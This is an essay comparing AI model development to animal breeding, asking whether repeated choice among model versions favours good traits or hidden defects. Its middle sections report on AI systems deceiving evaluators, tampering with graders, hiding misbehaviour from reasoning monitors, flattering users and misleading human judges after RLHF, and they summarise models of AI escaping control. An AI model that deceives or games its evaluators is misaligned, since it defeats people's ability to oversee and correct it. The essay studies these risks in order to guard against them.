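Users of image generators often see four pictures and keep one, and the pictures they keep can end up in the next model's training data. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) derives mathematically what happens if this repeats.

In their theory, a person's liking for an output is its reward, r, and the chance of picking an output is proportional to e^r. The next model trains only on the picked outputs. If each pick is from a very large number of candidates, then:

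new probability of an output = old probability × e^r ÷ average e^r

The factor that multiplies the old probability corresponds to relative success in the Price equation. If r is the reward, the average of e^r rises each round by the variance of e^r divided by its mean. This has the same form as Fisher's theorem. With fewer candidates, the reward still rises, but more slowly.

For example, suppose that 10% of a model's answers are flattering and that e^r is twice as high for those as for the rest. The odds of a flattering answer then double every round, so the share reaches 18% after one round and 78% after five. Eventually only the best-liked kind of output remains, so the average reward approaches its maximum and the differences in reward between outputs disappear.

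The proof assumes that people's tastes stay fixed, that the reward has an upper limit, and that each new model reproduces the picked outputs perfectly. Its result is compatible with that of Roe and colleagues, whose imitation runs had transmission losses and no selection.

Ferbach and colleagues also tested the loop on a model that generates small pictures of ten kinds of object, with an image classifier choosing instead of people. When the classifier rewarded pictures of aeroplanes, the generator soon made almost nothing else. When it rewarded any picture it could identify with confidence, some kinds still became more common than others, although the reward did not specify any kind. Adding real images to each round's training data kept the kinds in roughly equal proportions, and the reward still rose.

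People's tastes may also shift towards whatever they see often. Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, added this to the theory and ran a similar picture experiment, again with a classifier in place of human raters. When the initial taste was for aeroplanes, they rose from about 10% of the pictures to more than 95% in 20 rounds, and when it was for cats, cats took over instead. When 90% of each round's training data were real images, the proportions stayed close to equal with either initial taste. When half were real, four kinds of picture that the researchers wanted to protect ended up at about 6–8% each.

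Meta used a similar loop in post-training Llama 3, training each model on the best of its predecessor's answers. But developers generally train on other data too, so partial narrowing seems more likely than complete collapse.

### Reusing old comparisons

A developer can also reuse raters' old comparisons, or the reward model it built from them. A new model, even one built on a different base model, then learns what earlier raters liked. Those raters may have habits and opinions that nobody meant to pass on.

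In a small experiment on this question, researchers used DPO to train separate copies of a Qwen model with half a billion weights for the United States, the United Kingdom, Chile and Mexico. The training data for each copy was about 600 pairs of answers compared by people in that country, taken only from conversations on neutral subjects.

They then measured 22 features of style in the American and British models' answers to neutral prompts. The average Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two distributions are identical, was 0.147. The largest differences were in length and the use of digits, but only three features differed reliably: the American model used more colons and slightly more varied words, and the British one used more question marks.

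Even this carry-over may be smaller than it looks. The researchers had only about 145 answers per model and sorted each feature into 50 bins, so two batches of answers from the same model would also have shown some divergence. A classifier that used style to identify which model had written an answer was right only 53% of the time.

The researchers found no reliable sign that opinions carried over. In opinion surveys, none of the four models answered clearly more like people in its own country than like people in other countries. Opinions might carry over more in a larger model with more comparisons.

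### Keeping the same recipe and the same users

A trait can also return in a model that has neither the old weights nor the old data, because the company still wants the same things. Developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic write behaviour specifications, documents that set out how their models should act. Forethought argues that companies will tend to revise these only gradually. Many teams have to agree on a change, developers have built training pipelines around the current version, and billions of conversations have already exposed its weak points.

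A model's traits can carry over because users get used to its manner and other companies build software that relies on what it will refuse to do. For example, people who missed GPT-4o influenced the manner of OpenAI's later models. Public expectations can also protect good traits. If people expect chatbots to treat political parties impartially, a company whose chatbot stopped doing so would probably face protests.

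Forethought offers arguments but no measurements. Data on open models, however, suggest how strong shared habits among developers can be. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) studied the family trees of 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, a site where people publish models and adapt one another's. Related models resembled each other more than random pairs did, as Lewontin's condition requires. Yet two models adapted from the same parent resembled each other more than either resembled the parent.

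That pattern is consistent with developers making similar changes, such as dropping languages other than English, but not with independent copying errors. The study compared the models' descriptions, including licences and languages, not their behaviour. Similar pressures could still make successive chatbots alike even when little passes directly from one to the next.

### Goblins in three releases

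Few published figures track one trait across several commercial releases. xAI has published sycophancy rates for three versions of Grok, and OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a less serious habit in more detail.

After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, the word "goblin" became 175% more common in ChatGPT's answers, usually as a metaphor, and "gremlin" became 52% more common. OpenAI did not find this alarming. The habit grew again with GPT-5.4, and this time the company traced it to a "Nerdy" personality that users could select. Responses with that personality made up 2.5% of the total but contained 66.7% of the uses of "goblin", so the word was about 80 times as frequent there as in other responses.

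During training, a reward meant to make the Nerdy personality playful gave higher scores to answers that mentioned goblins and similar creatures. OpenAI applied the reward only to that personality, but mentions rose at nearly the same relative rate in answers written without the personality. The company describes a loop in which model-written answers containing goblins became training examples, which made later answers more likely to mention them. It found many such examples in the training data for GPT-5.5. That model never had a Nerdy setting, but it mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4 did.

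This agrees with what Roe and colleagues found, since the trait kept growing while a reward encouraged it. The figures don't show how much of the growth came from the reward and how much from the reused answers. There is also no sign that users had chosen versions for their goblins.

### What breaks transmission

Switching to a new base model removes traits stored only in the old weights. Judging by the evidence from subliminal learning, it also weakens the hidden transfer of traits through training data. But traits still carry over if the company trains them in again with the same rewards and comparisons.

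Rewriting the behaviour specification can change a model's traits, but only those that somebody has thought to mention. Most verbal habits are too minor to include, and new wording has no effect until engineers also change the training that implements it.

Targeted retraining works best on a trait that is easy to define. Forethought expects developers to overwrite narrow, noticeable behaviours easily but to have more trouble with general attitudes. For example, xAI reduced Grok's sycophancy about simple facts but not how much its answers depended on users' beliefs. Even a narrow fix can miss related habits. When OpenAI searched its training data for goblins, it also found too many mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons.

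A trait can also carry over because companies begin training one model before they have finished studying the last. OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered mentions of the creatures out of its training data. By the time it found the cause, GPT-5.5 was already in training, so it had to add an instruction to Codex, its coding agent, telling the model not to mention goblins.

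## Does repeated choice favour good models, or models whose defects do not show?

Engineers who build on a winning variant also inherit its faults, including hidden defects, which the selection criterion did not detect. A hidden defect may be in the winner by chance or because it comes with something people like. It may also be there because people reject the variants whose faults they can see, which is the only one of the three cases where choosing favours concealment itself.

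### Chance, hitchhiking and concealment

Suppose some of a developer's variants invent legal citations, and raters never check citations. If this defect is unrelated to anything raters like, it survives only by chance. If three in ten variants have it, there is a 30% chance that the winner has it, so choosing makes it no more common on average. A particular developer can still get stuck with it, as some dog breeds did with disease mutations.

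The habit of inventing citations tends to spread if the variants that have it also write the thorough-looking answers that raters prefer. Unrewarded traits spread in the same way in Soubki and colleagues' simulation.

Repeated choice favours hidden defects only if raters check for defects. If they look up a few citations and vote against answers with false ones, a variant that never invents citations gains votes, but so does one whose inventions are harder to spot. This can happen without any plan to deceive. Some weeds came to resemble rice because farmers pulled up the ones they recognised, and voting can select for hidden defects in the same way.

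Repeated choice therefore favours hiding a fault only when raters penalise it. If they don't mind the fault, or never look for it, a variant gains nothing by hiding it.

Here is a calculation with invented numbers:

visible faults = share of answers with a fault × share of those faults that raters notice

Suppose 20% of a model's answers have a fault and raters notice half of those faults, so they see a fault in 10% of answers. After several rounds of choosing, they see one in only 5%. The model may now make half as many faulty answers, or it may make as many as before while raters notice only a quarter of the faults.

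Repeated choice probably favours both. If the number of mistakes and how noticeable they are vary between variants by the same proportion, and the two are unrelated, choosing should reduce both by about the same factor. About 14% of answers would then have a fault, and raters would notice about 35% of those faults. The model would be better, but by less than it seems, because visible faults would have halved while the faults that raters miss would have fallen only from 10% of answers to about 9%. If variants differ mainly in how noticeable their mistakes are, missed faults would become more common.

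A developer could tell the explanations apart by having experts examine winners and losers from many rounds. If a fault survives by chance, it should be equally common in both groups. If it hitchhikes on popular traits, it should be more common in winners than in losers overall, but not more common than in losers with equally popular traits. If choice favours faults that do not show, the winners' faults should be harder for raters to find than the losers'.

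### Why some writers expect selection to be benign

The economist Tyler Cowen argued in *Consumers vs. mates as a source of selection pressure* (Marginal Revolution, March 2026) that consumers put fairly harmless pressures on AI models. In nature, a preference can spread even if it is bad for those who have it. Cowen's example is women who prefer "cads", men who sleep around. Their sons may do the same and have many children, which spreads the women's genes. An AI model spreads when it pleases customers, who then pay for it, influence others and buy its successor. Cowen sees incentives towards usefulness and sycophancy, but nothing comparable to the incentive that favours cads. His main caveat is that armed forces also buy models and value obedience, though he thinks the danger there comes from the people giving the orders.

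In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, Heylighen (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from biology. Organisms have to stay alive and compete for resources, so natural selection gave them a drive to survive and often a drive to dominate. A language model does nothing to keep itself running, because data centre staff and hardware do that. People select models for usefulness, which Heylighen expects to make them submissive or sycophantic, the opposite of selfish. He worries less about selfish models than about chatbots that confirm unrealistic or unhealthy beliefs.

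The most detailed version of the benign view is *The Selfish Machine?* (Boudry and Friederich, 2025), a reply to Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher who argued in 2023 that natural selection would make AI systems selfish. As Boudry and Friederich summarise it, his argument is that AI development meets Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection, and that selection in nature typically produces selfish creatures. Altruism evolves only in special circumstances, such as between relatives, which Hendrycks thinks are unlikely to apply to advanced AI. He therefore expects the most ruthless systems to spread.

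Boudry and Friederich accept that Lewontin's conditions hold, but argue that Hendrycks's conclusion applies only to blind selection, where no intelligent being picks the parents. Dogs meet the conditions too, yet breeders made many dogs gentle by killing aggressive ones or not breeding from them. Biologists usually call a species domesticated when people control its reproduction, and people control which AI models get built and released. Boudry and Friederich therefore expect developers to try to weed out models that show signs of selfishness or deceit.

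They accept that domesticated AI can be unsafe, since people have bred fighting dogs and an army could build lethal AI in the same way. They also agree with Hendrycks that AI systems copying themselves without human control would be dangerous. Boudry returned to the argument in *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026), where he calls Darwinian selection a proven mechanism for producing selfish and aggressive creatures, both in computers and in nature.

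This argument is a good reply to the prediction that models will evolve to seek power. It applies much less to hidden defects, most of which have nothing to do with power. The company that selected hens in single cages controlled their breeding and still ended up with birds that killed their cage mates. Boudry and Friederich themselves quote Darwin's remark that "Man can act only on external and visible characters", whereas nature can act on every internal organ. Cowen's argument has a similar gap, because a customer can be happy with a wrong answer until they find out it is wrong.

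*AI and Evolution*, an essay that makes much the same case as Hendrycks, addresses the problem more directly. It argues that people can measure whether an AI system achieves its goals but not how it does so, so they will copy the most effective systems, including any whose harmful or illegal methods go undetected.

Boudry and Friederich discuss only deliberate concealment, in which an AI system works out what people are selecting for and hides its true aims. They object that this scenario assumes the selfishness it is supposed to explain. For natural selection to be responsible, the selfishness would also have to grow gradually over many generations without developers responding effectively, and they see no compelling reason to expect that.

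Neither objection applies to unplanned concealment. A variant's mistakes can be hard to spot without it having a selfish aim, and developers may fail to respond because they miss the mistakes too. In Heylighen's account, an animal that likes sweet fruit will sometimes eat a poisonous one, but natural selection removes animals that make such mistakes systematically. Raters usually lose nothing by preferring a fluent wrong answer, so they might go on missing the mistakes.

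### A model in which capability and deception both increase

Harris turns the worry about deception into a mathematical model. In it, AI systems design their successors, and people decide how much computing power each system's descendants get. That amount is the system's fitness, and it has two parts:

fitness = contribution from capability + contribution from deceiving evaluators

He assumes that the two qualities pass to successors independently, so a deceptive system is neither more nor less likely to design a capable successor. He also assumes that fitness has an upper limit, and that every system has at least some fixed, nonzero chance of producing a "locked" copy, which has the same fitness and produces only copies of itself.

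Without locked copies, fitness could fall forever, because each system might design a worse successor. Locked copies preserve good designs while the population produces new ones. Fitter lines then outgrow the rest. A line with fitness 13 grows 13/12 times as fast per generation as one with fitness 12, so if they start at equal size, it is about 55 times as common after 50 generations.

Harris proves that average fitness approaches the highest value that any line can reach. Suppose capability can add at most 10 to fitness and deception at most 3. A system can reach the highest total, 13, only by having the maximum of both, so selection drives both to their limits.

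Developers roughly meet the locking condition, because they can store old weights and build on them again. It is less clear that the two contributions simply add up. Addition means that deception is worth as much to an excellent system as to a poor one, but a model that makes fewer mistakes has less to hide. Let c be the share of a model's answers that are correct, and h the share of its wrong answers that raters accept. If raters accept every correct answer, they approve this share of the total:

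c + (1 − c)h

If a model is right 60% of the time and raters accept half of its mistakes, its approval rate is 80%. If raters accepted 60% of its mistakes, approval would rise by four points. For a model that is right 95% of the time, the same change would add only half a point. The pressure to conceal ordinary mistakes therefore weakens as models become more accurate. The pressure to become more accurate also weakens as raters accept more mistakes. If they already accept 95% of a model's mistakes, making it right ten percentage points more often adds only half a point of approval.

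Harris's conclusion should hold whenever more of either quality always raises fitness, even if fitness isn't strictly their sum. The predicted result may then take much longer to appear. The conclusion can fail if deception lowers fitness, for example because users discover it and the developer withdraws the model.

The assumption that capability and deception are independent matters more. Suppose each unit of deception lowers capability by two units. If capability is limited to 10 and deception to 3, the highest total is 10, which a system reaches by not deceiving at all. If each unit of deception lowers capability by only half a unit, the highest total is 11.5, with deception at its maximum of 3 and capability down to 8.5. Selection would then favour a deceptive system over a more capable one that does not deceive. If more capable systems are also better at deceiving people, selecting for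 capability alone would increase deception as a correlated response.

Harris suggests that allocating computing power by purely objective criteria, such as performance on a well-defined task, may help more than relying on human judgment. This would remove the direct reward for deceiving human evaluators, though he notes that systems could still exploit flaws in the test. It would not prevent a correlated response, in which selecting for one trait also changes other traits linked to it. Objective criteria also suit mathematics, where a computer can check an answer, much better than they suit advice about a quarrel.

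Automated graders can also be deceived. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) cites a 2026 evaluation at OpenAI involving roughly 1,200 AI agents. Much of the agents' activity went into understanding, fooling or tampering with the system that graded them.

### When penalties favour real compliance

Lo and Zhao ask when penalties favour AI systems that really behave well over systems that only appear to. Their model has four inherited types:

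- A self-directed system puts all its resources into its own replication.
- A compliant system does what benefits people, which reduces its offspring by a share c.
- A display system is self-directed but pays a cost, c_D, to look compliant.
- An escape system pays a cost, c_E, to replicate outside human control.

Evaluators misjudge self-directed and compliant systems with probability ε. Any system they judge to be self-directed loses a share π of its offspring. Display and escape systems always avoid the penalty. In Lo and Zhao's example, compliance reduces a system's offspring by 10%, display by 15% and escape by 20%, and ε is 10%. The table gives each type's offspring as a fraction of what it would have without any of these losses.

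| Type | Formula | Penalty of 10% | Penalty of 30% | Penalty of 90% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Self-directed | 1 − (1 − ε)π | 0.910 | 0.730 | 0.190 |
| Compliant | (1 − c)(1 − επ) | 0.891 | 0.873 | 0.819 |
| Display | 1 − c_D | 0.850 | 0.850 | 0.850 |
| Escape | 1 − c_E | 0.800 | 0.800 | 0.800 |

Under a weak penalty, self-directed systems do best because evaluators take too little from them. Under a severe one, display does best because evaluators wrongly punish some compliant systems and never punish display. Comparing the formulas gives the range in which compliance beats everything else:

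c ÷ (1 − 2ε + cε) < π < (the smaller of c_D and c_E, minus c) ÷ (ε(1 − c))

In the example, the penalty has to be between about 12% and 56%.

The range of penalties that work narrows sharply as evaluators make more errors. With the same costs and an error rate of 20%, the formulas give a range of only 16% to 28%, and above an error rate of about 27% no penalty works. A developer who discards every variant that fails a test in effect applies a penalty of 100%. Compliance then wins only if the test wrongly fails fewer than about 6% of compliant variants.

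The upper limit on penalties may not apply generally. If evaluators caught display systems at least as often as they wrongly punished compliant ones, compliance would beat display at any penalty, because it takes less effort in this example. But that assumption about effort may be too optimistic, since chatbots can often produce a confident tone more easily than a correct answer. If display takes less effort than compliance and evaluators never catch it, no penalty can make compliance win.

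Lo and Zhao describe their thresholds as theoretical conditions, not forecasts, but they cite a 2025 example of the pattern. Researchers penalised reasoning models for misbehaviour visible in their written reasoning. Under strong pressure, the models learned to hide the misbehaviour instead of stopping it.

Another part of the model gives some support to the benign view. AI systems that share weights or computers can all fail at once, and people may choose to restore the ones that have helped them. Selection can then favour helpful behaviour even though it is a disadvantage in normal times. This works only if people can tell which systems are helpful and those systems still need people to restore them.

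### What raters approved after preference training

In the best-known experiment with human judges, Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested whether preference training makes a model's mistakes harder to catch (*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, 2024). They used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to train models with about seven billion weights to answer questions about a long text and to write programs.

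For the questions, the researchers tried one reward model based on people's judgments of similar answers and another based on Arena votes. Programs earned an automatic reward for passing the two simplest tests available. Then 35 experienced readers judged the answers, with three minutes for each, and 10 students judged the programs, with ten minutes for each. The judges didn't know whether an output came from the model before or after this training.

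| Task and source of reward | Change in approval, in points | Wrong outputs accepted before | Wrong outputs accepted after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Questions, judgments of similar answers | +6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, Arena votes | +9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | +14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Accuracy barely improved in any of the three cases. After training, the models defended wrong answers more consistently and invented more convincing evidence. Their faulty programs became harder to read but often passed the tests the students wrote. When the researchers rewarded correctness itself, accuracy rose, and the models misled people far less often.

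The programming result, if it holds, also counts against relying on objective criteria alone. No human judged the programs during training, yet people accepted more of the faulty ones afterwards. The automatic reward checked roughly what the students would have checked, so it tended to miss the same faults.

But the results may well not hold. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll review the code and experiments and argue that major bugs may explain a significant part of the findings. They think the bugs made the training unrealistic and very easy to exploit. When they corrected one of the experiments, they found no evidence for the original claims. They still accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people, and say this has happened in production systems.

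Even if the figures from Wen and colleagues were sound, they would measure the effects of training, because nobody in the experiment chose between finished versions. The figures do suggest that a developer who used human approval to choose between the models from before and after training would have picked the later one in all three cases and gained almost no accuracy.

### Winning over simulated audiences and clients

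Two later experiments replaced the human judges with simulations. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained models to win over audiences in three competitive settings. In marketing, sales rose by 6.3% and deceptive claims by 14.0%. In elections, vote share rose by 4.9%, disinformation by 22.3% and populist rhetoric by 12.5%. On social media, engagement rose by 7.5%, disinformation by 188.6% and promotion of harmful behaviour by 16.3%. The models misbehaved even when their instructions required them to remain truthful.

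These increases are relative, so the largest may have started from a very low level. It is also unclear whether the falsehoods themselves won the audiences over, which would mean that selection favoured successful deception, or whether they were hitchhiking on a more persuasive style. The experiment also differs from people choosing between checkpoints, because its audiences were simulated and its models changed through training.

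In *Evolving Deception*, Ying, Dai and colleagues (2026) had AI agents compete for contracts in 50 invented scenarios. Two bidders each had a private profile listing their true abilities, limits, costs and timelines. A client chose between them using only their public statements, while an auditor compared those statements with the profiles. GPT-4o played both the client and the auditor. After a session, a bidder reviewed what had happened and rewrote its own instructions once.

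The researchers tested six models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Without any instruction either to deceive or to be honest, all six won more often after the revision and also deceived more:

| Measure | Range across models before | Range across models after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Contests won | 2–10% | 20–48% |
| Sessions with at least one falsehood | 84–94% | 90–98% |
| Turns containing deception | 36–64% | 48–78% |

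After the revision, the client chose the bidders more often even though the abilities in their private profiles had not changed. This is clearly selection for appearances, but it is less clear that the extra deception caused the gain. Almost every session already contained a falsehood before the revision, when the bidders rarely won, so much of the gain may have come from presenting the bid better.

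Explicit guidance produced mixed results. When the researchers steered the revision towards honesty, Gemini won every contest and used deception in only about 40% of its turns, but the auditor counted more separate false claims per session than in the unguided runs. Strategies steered towards deception worked better in new situations. In nine unseen scenarios, Qwen won every contest with a deceptive strategy and 67% with one steered towards honesty.

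These results seem too weak to support Ying and colleagues' conclusion that deception is the dominant strategy under competition. Their experiment also differs greatly from repeated choice between checkpoints. It revised the bidders only once, by changing their written instructions rather than their weights. The client was a model that could not check any claim, whereas a real customer could ask for references or refuse to hire the same firm again.

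None of these experiments had people choose between finished versions of a model. In the best-documented case from a released model, users of GPT-4o liked being validated, and bad advice came with the validation. The bad advice seems to have been favoured more because it came with something users liked than because the defect was hidden, since the flattery was easy to see.

Concealment would be harder to document, because a fault that raters, testers and users all miss produces no complaints. Even if there are too few rounds of choice for selection alone to produce concealment, training between rounds can produce mistakes that are hard to spot, and a developer who picks the version with the highest approval will tend to keep them.

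## How can those who choose change what survives?

Developers who dislike the traits their choices favour can change how they score variants, who judges them, or which variants they choose from. To keep selection for one prized trait from worsening others, breeders have long either set a minimum standard for every trait they care about or combined the traits into one score.

### Minimum standards and selection indexes

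A minimum standard removes every candidate that falls below it, however good the candidate is otherwise. A safety test that can block a launch works this way, so popularity can't make up for a dangerous fault.

Minimum standards leave fewer variants to choose from. If a developer sets five standards and each variant has an independent 80% chance of meeting each one, only about three in ten variants will meet all five. The best of three variants rates on average 0.85 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 1.54 for the best of ten. Exceeding a standard also gives a variant no advantage, so if raters dislike a required trait, the winner will often have only just enough of it to pass.

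A selection index gives each trait a weight and adds up the results, so a very good score on one trait can make up for a slightly poor score on another. Hazel (1943), in *The genetic basis for constructing selection indexes*, listed what a breeder needs to know to set the weights: how much each trait is worth, how much it varies, how heritable it is, and how the traits correlate. Van der Werf (2005) gives the formula in *Genetic change of multiple traits*, a set of course notes:

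**b = P⁻¹Gv**

Here b is the list of weights, and v is the value the breeder puts on each true trait. P contains the variances and covariances of the measured scores, and G contains the covariances between the measured scores and the true traits. Multiplying by the inverse of P stops the index from counting information twice when two scores overlap.

As an invented example, suppose a developer has a vote rating and an accuracy score for each variant, both in standard deviations. Real differences between variants account for half of the variance in ratings and 80% of the variance in accuracy scores. True appeal and true accuracy have a covariance of −0.2, because raters like long answers, which contain more mistakes. The diagonal entries are then 1 and 1 in P and 0.5 and 0.8 in G, and the off-diagonal entries are −0.2 in both.

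A developer who values only appeal gets weights of 0.48 for the rating and −0.10 for accuracy. One who values appeal and accuracy equally gets weights of 0.44 and 0.69.

| | Vote rating | Accuracy score | Index, only appeal valued | Index, both valued equally |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Variant A | +1.5 | −0.5 | 0.77 | 0.31 |
| Variant B | +0.8 | +0.6 | 0.32 | 0.76 |

Version A wins if the developer counts only votes. Version B wins if the developer gives accuracy more than half as much weight as appeal, so it also wins when the two count equally.

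The negative weight is correct if only appeal matters, because a low accuracy score is a small sign that the variant's appeal is real. In an example by van der Werf, an index for heavier cattle favours animals that eat a lot, because heavy eaters tend to be heavy. The index penalises them only if the breeder puts a high price on feed, and at a more realistic price it would still favour them. In the chatbot example, accuracy counts against a variant until the developer values it at least 13% as highly as appeal, so valuing accuracy only slightly may achieve nothing.

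*Long-term comparison between index selection and optimal independent culling* (Batista, Gaynor and colleagues, 2021) compares minimum standards with an index over 20 simulated cycles of crop breeding with two competing traits. The two methods gave similar gains if the breeder set the minimums at their best levels. Minimums that were equally strict for both traits did worse, even when the traits were equally valuable. Finding the best levels requires knowing how valuable each trait is, so people who use minimum standards still have to decide that.

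Both tools also strengthened the negative correlation between the traits. With almost perfect measurement, it grew by 64% under the index and 29% under minimum standards. Weights that suit the first few rounds may therefore need revising later.

### How dairy breeders turned fertility around

Dairy cattle provide the best long record of breeders changing what they select for. *Genome changes due to artificial selection in U.S. Holstein cattle* (Ma, Sonstegard and colleagues, 2019) reports that annual milk yield in US Holsteins rose by 79% from 1964 to 2004, from 6,309 to 11,324 kg, and that by the end cows took about 30 days longer to conceive. Throughout that period, the University of Minnesota kept one line of Holsteins unselected and managed it the same way as a line selected for milk. Neither milk yield nor fertility changed in the unselected line, so selection must have caused most of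 the decline in fertility.

The national index focused on production until 1994, according to Ag Proud's *Genetic tools have reversed cow fertility decline*. Breeders then added the length of a cow's productive life, which indirectly favours fertile cows. In August 2003 they added a direct measure, daughter pregnancy rate, and gave it 7% of the total emphasis (VanRaden and Seykora, 2003, *Fertility and calving ease in Net Merit*). The average number of inseminations per conception fell from 2.5 in 2010 to 2.0 in 2020.

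Breeding accounts for only part of the rise in dairy cows' pregnancy rates since 2000. Observed rates have risen faster than genetic merit, which *Factors That Optimize Reproductive Efficiency in Dairy Herds* takes as a sign that better management helped. *Temporal trends in estimated breeding values for daughter fertility* (Morton, 2023) cites a US study in which bulls' genetic merit for fertility had fallen by 12 units since 1975 and recovered by only 2 by 2017.

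Morton's own figures, from Australia, show how slow a correction can be. Fertility entered the national index in 2004, but the average fertility score of Holsteins that calved, which was 111 in 1980, did not reach its low of 102 until 2013. By 2022 it had recovered only to 105. Morton estimates that the decline reduced the share of cows pregnant by the sixth week of breeding by 13 to 16 percentage points. The delay was partly due to older cows staying in the herds. A chatbot developer can replace a model for everyone within days, so it should be able to correct a problem faster once somebody measures it.

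Norwegian dairy breeders avoided most of the loss of fertility by making it one of their selection criteria early on. According to *Genetic control of reproduction in dairy cows under grazing conditions*, several measures of fertility stayed fairly constant in the Norwegian Red breed between 1985 and 2005, while fertility declined globally.

The weight on a trait need not be large. CDCB's *National dairy genetic index update base change set for April 2025* reports that the weight on daughter pregnancy rate fell from 4.1% to 2.1%, while the weights on two other fertility measures rose slightly. USDA (2025) expects the new index to lower daughter pregnancy rate by only 0.2 percentage points per decade and to raise cows' conception rate by about 2. Breeders can knowingly accept a small loss, which they could not do before they measured fertility.

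Valuing a trait is not enough to make it survive if it is measured poorly. Feed efficiency accounts for about 14% of the value in the Holstein index but only 7% of the emphasis when USDA ranks young bulls, because few cows have feed records. An index for chatbots is likely to have the same problem with the quality of personal advice. If so, better tests of advice would do more to help good advice survive than giving it a higher weight.

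### Launch rules for chatbots

After withdrawing its flattering GPT-4o update, OpenAI promised to treat hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as possible reasons to block a launch. It committed to blocking launches based on indirect measurements or testers' impressions, even when A/B tests look good. Under this rule, some testers' feeling that the April update was slightly off could have been enough to block it. The company also said it would add sycophancy tests to its launch process and sometimes let volunteers try a model early and comment on it.

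A veto based on testers' impressions can block a good model, because those impressions may reflect personal taste. Volunteers may also differ from ordinary users, but they can explain what they dislike, which is information that a return rate doesn't provide.

OpenAI's later *GPT-5 system card* reports significant advances in reducing sycophancy. The *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) compares the default ChatGPT model of 15 August 2025 with an update of 3 October. More than 170 mental health experts had helped OpenAI improve how the model responds to people in distress, and responses that fell short of the desired behaviour became 65–80% less common. OpenAI also created new sets of test conversations, including one on emotional reliance.

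The 65–80% reduction was measured on a deployed model, but by OpenAI itself, and it came from improving the model, not from choosing differently among finished variants. Such results also don't show whether a bad score has ever stopped a launch, and OpenAI's push for more daily users that October suggests that the old criterion still applied.

xAI released Grok 4.1 even though it scored much worse than Grok 4 on a sycophancy test. The company then improved its training, and Grok 4.20 did better. A test that can't block a launch can therefore still help engineers decide what to fix, but users get the worse model in the meantime.

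### Raters who notice more

Developers can also keep approval as the criterion and help raters notice more mistakes. Suppose one variant has a polished style and is right 80% of the time, and raters accept 90% of its mistakes. A plainer variant is right 90% of the time, and raters accept half of its mistakes. Raters then approve 98% of the polished variant's answers and 95% of the plainer one's.

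If a fact-checking tool catches half of the mistakes that raters would have accepted, approval falls to 89% for the polished variant and 92.5% for the plainer, more accurate one, so the plainer variant wins. In this example, the plainer variant pulls ahead once the tool catches about 23% of those mistakes.

This calculation assumes that the tool catches both variants' mistakes equally well. If the polished variant's mistakes are harder for the tool to find, that variant may keep its lead, and repeated choice would then favour mistakes that raters miss even with the tool. Tools also help little in judging advice about a quarrel, because there may be nothing to look up. Experts could judge such answers better, but their time is expensive. They can have more influence by defining what a good answer is, as the mental health experts did for OpenAI.

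If better raters are too expensive, a developer can correct the votes instead. Arena's style control does this for length and formatting, but it can't correct for falsehoods that nobody noticed. Arena's optional accuracy ranking comes closer to assisted rating, because AI agents check the claims. Using assisted rating to choose between variants is still a promising proposal, and nobody has measured its effect on deployed models.

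### Longer tests, held-back users and retests

Tests before release usually compare a new version only with the one before it. To catch changes that build up gradually, a developer could keep a small group of users on an older version for several months while everyone else gets the new ones. After four releases, the developer could compare the two groups to measure the combined effect of all four.

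The held-back group doesn't have to be large by the standards of a popular chatbot. With about 38,000 people in each group, a developer would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between daily return rates of 40% and 41%. Detecting half that difference would take about four times as many people. But the held-back users miss improvements for months, and the developer has to keep running an old model. The developer would also have to measure more than return visits, for example by asking people how their decisions turned out. Otherwise, the longer test might favour a more habit-forming chatbot.

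Google's long studies of advertisements led it to change its product. The closest case for chatbots, Chai's 30-day test, did not measure whether users were better off, so the benefit for chatbot users is plausible but unproven.

Retesting the best-scoring variant with new voters removes the luck from its score. Meta's repeated experiments support the general method, and a second test requires little more than extra time. But new voters have the same tastes as the old ones, so a developer who retests winners without changing the criterion will only select more reliably for what raters like.

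### Watching the traits that nobody selects for

Morton concludes from the decline in cow fertility that breeders should monitor a wide range of traits, including ones that may matter only later. Soubki and colleagues recommend much the same for language models. They want developers to track unrewarded traits throughout reinforcement learning, not only in the finished model. If an undesirable trait is rising, they suggest subtracting a penalty:

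new reward = task reward − λ × amount of the trait

The number λ sets how strong the penalty is. The penalty may also affect other traits. If flattering answers tend to be warm, penalising flattery will probably make the model colder.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training*, tested whether developers can predict such effects before training starts. Their forecast uses the same kind of covariance as the Price equation:

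expected change in a trait ≈ κ × Cov(trait, new reward − old reward)

The covariance is calculated across several answers to the same prompt, then averaged over prompts. The constant κ reflects how far training moves the model.

For example, if a new reward model raises the scores of a 100-word and a 200-word answer by 0.2 and lowers those of a 300-word and a 400-word answer by 0.2, the covariance between length and score change is −20, so answers should get shorter. To calculate this, the developer needs only sample answers from the current model and their scores under the old and new reward models.

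Wang and colleagues trained a small Qwen model with 1.7 billion weights. They used an unaltered reward model as a control and eight altered ones that put different values on headers and bold text, list markers, closing summaries and lists of resources. They trained each of six starting models with each reward model, for a total of 54 runs of 200 steps each, and fixed every forecast before the runs began.

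Two of the eight alterations made answers grow out of control, so the main analysis excluded them under a rule set in advance. For the other six alterations, the forecast was in the same direction for all six starting models in 20 of 24 cases, and all 20 predictions were right. The forecast explained 82% of the change in headers, list markers and length.

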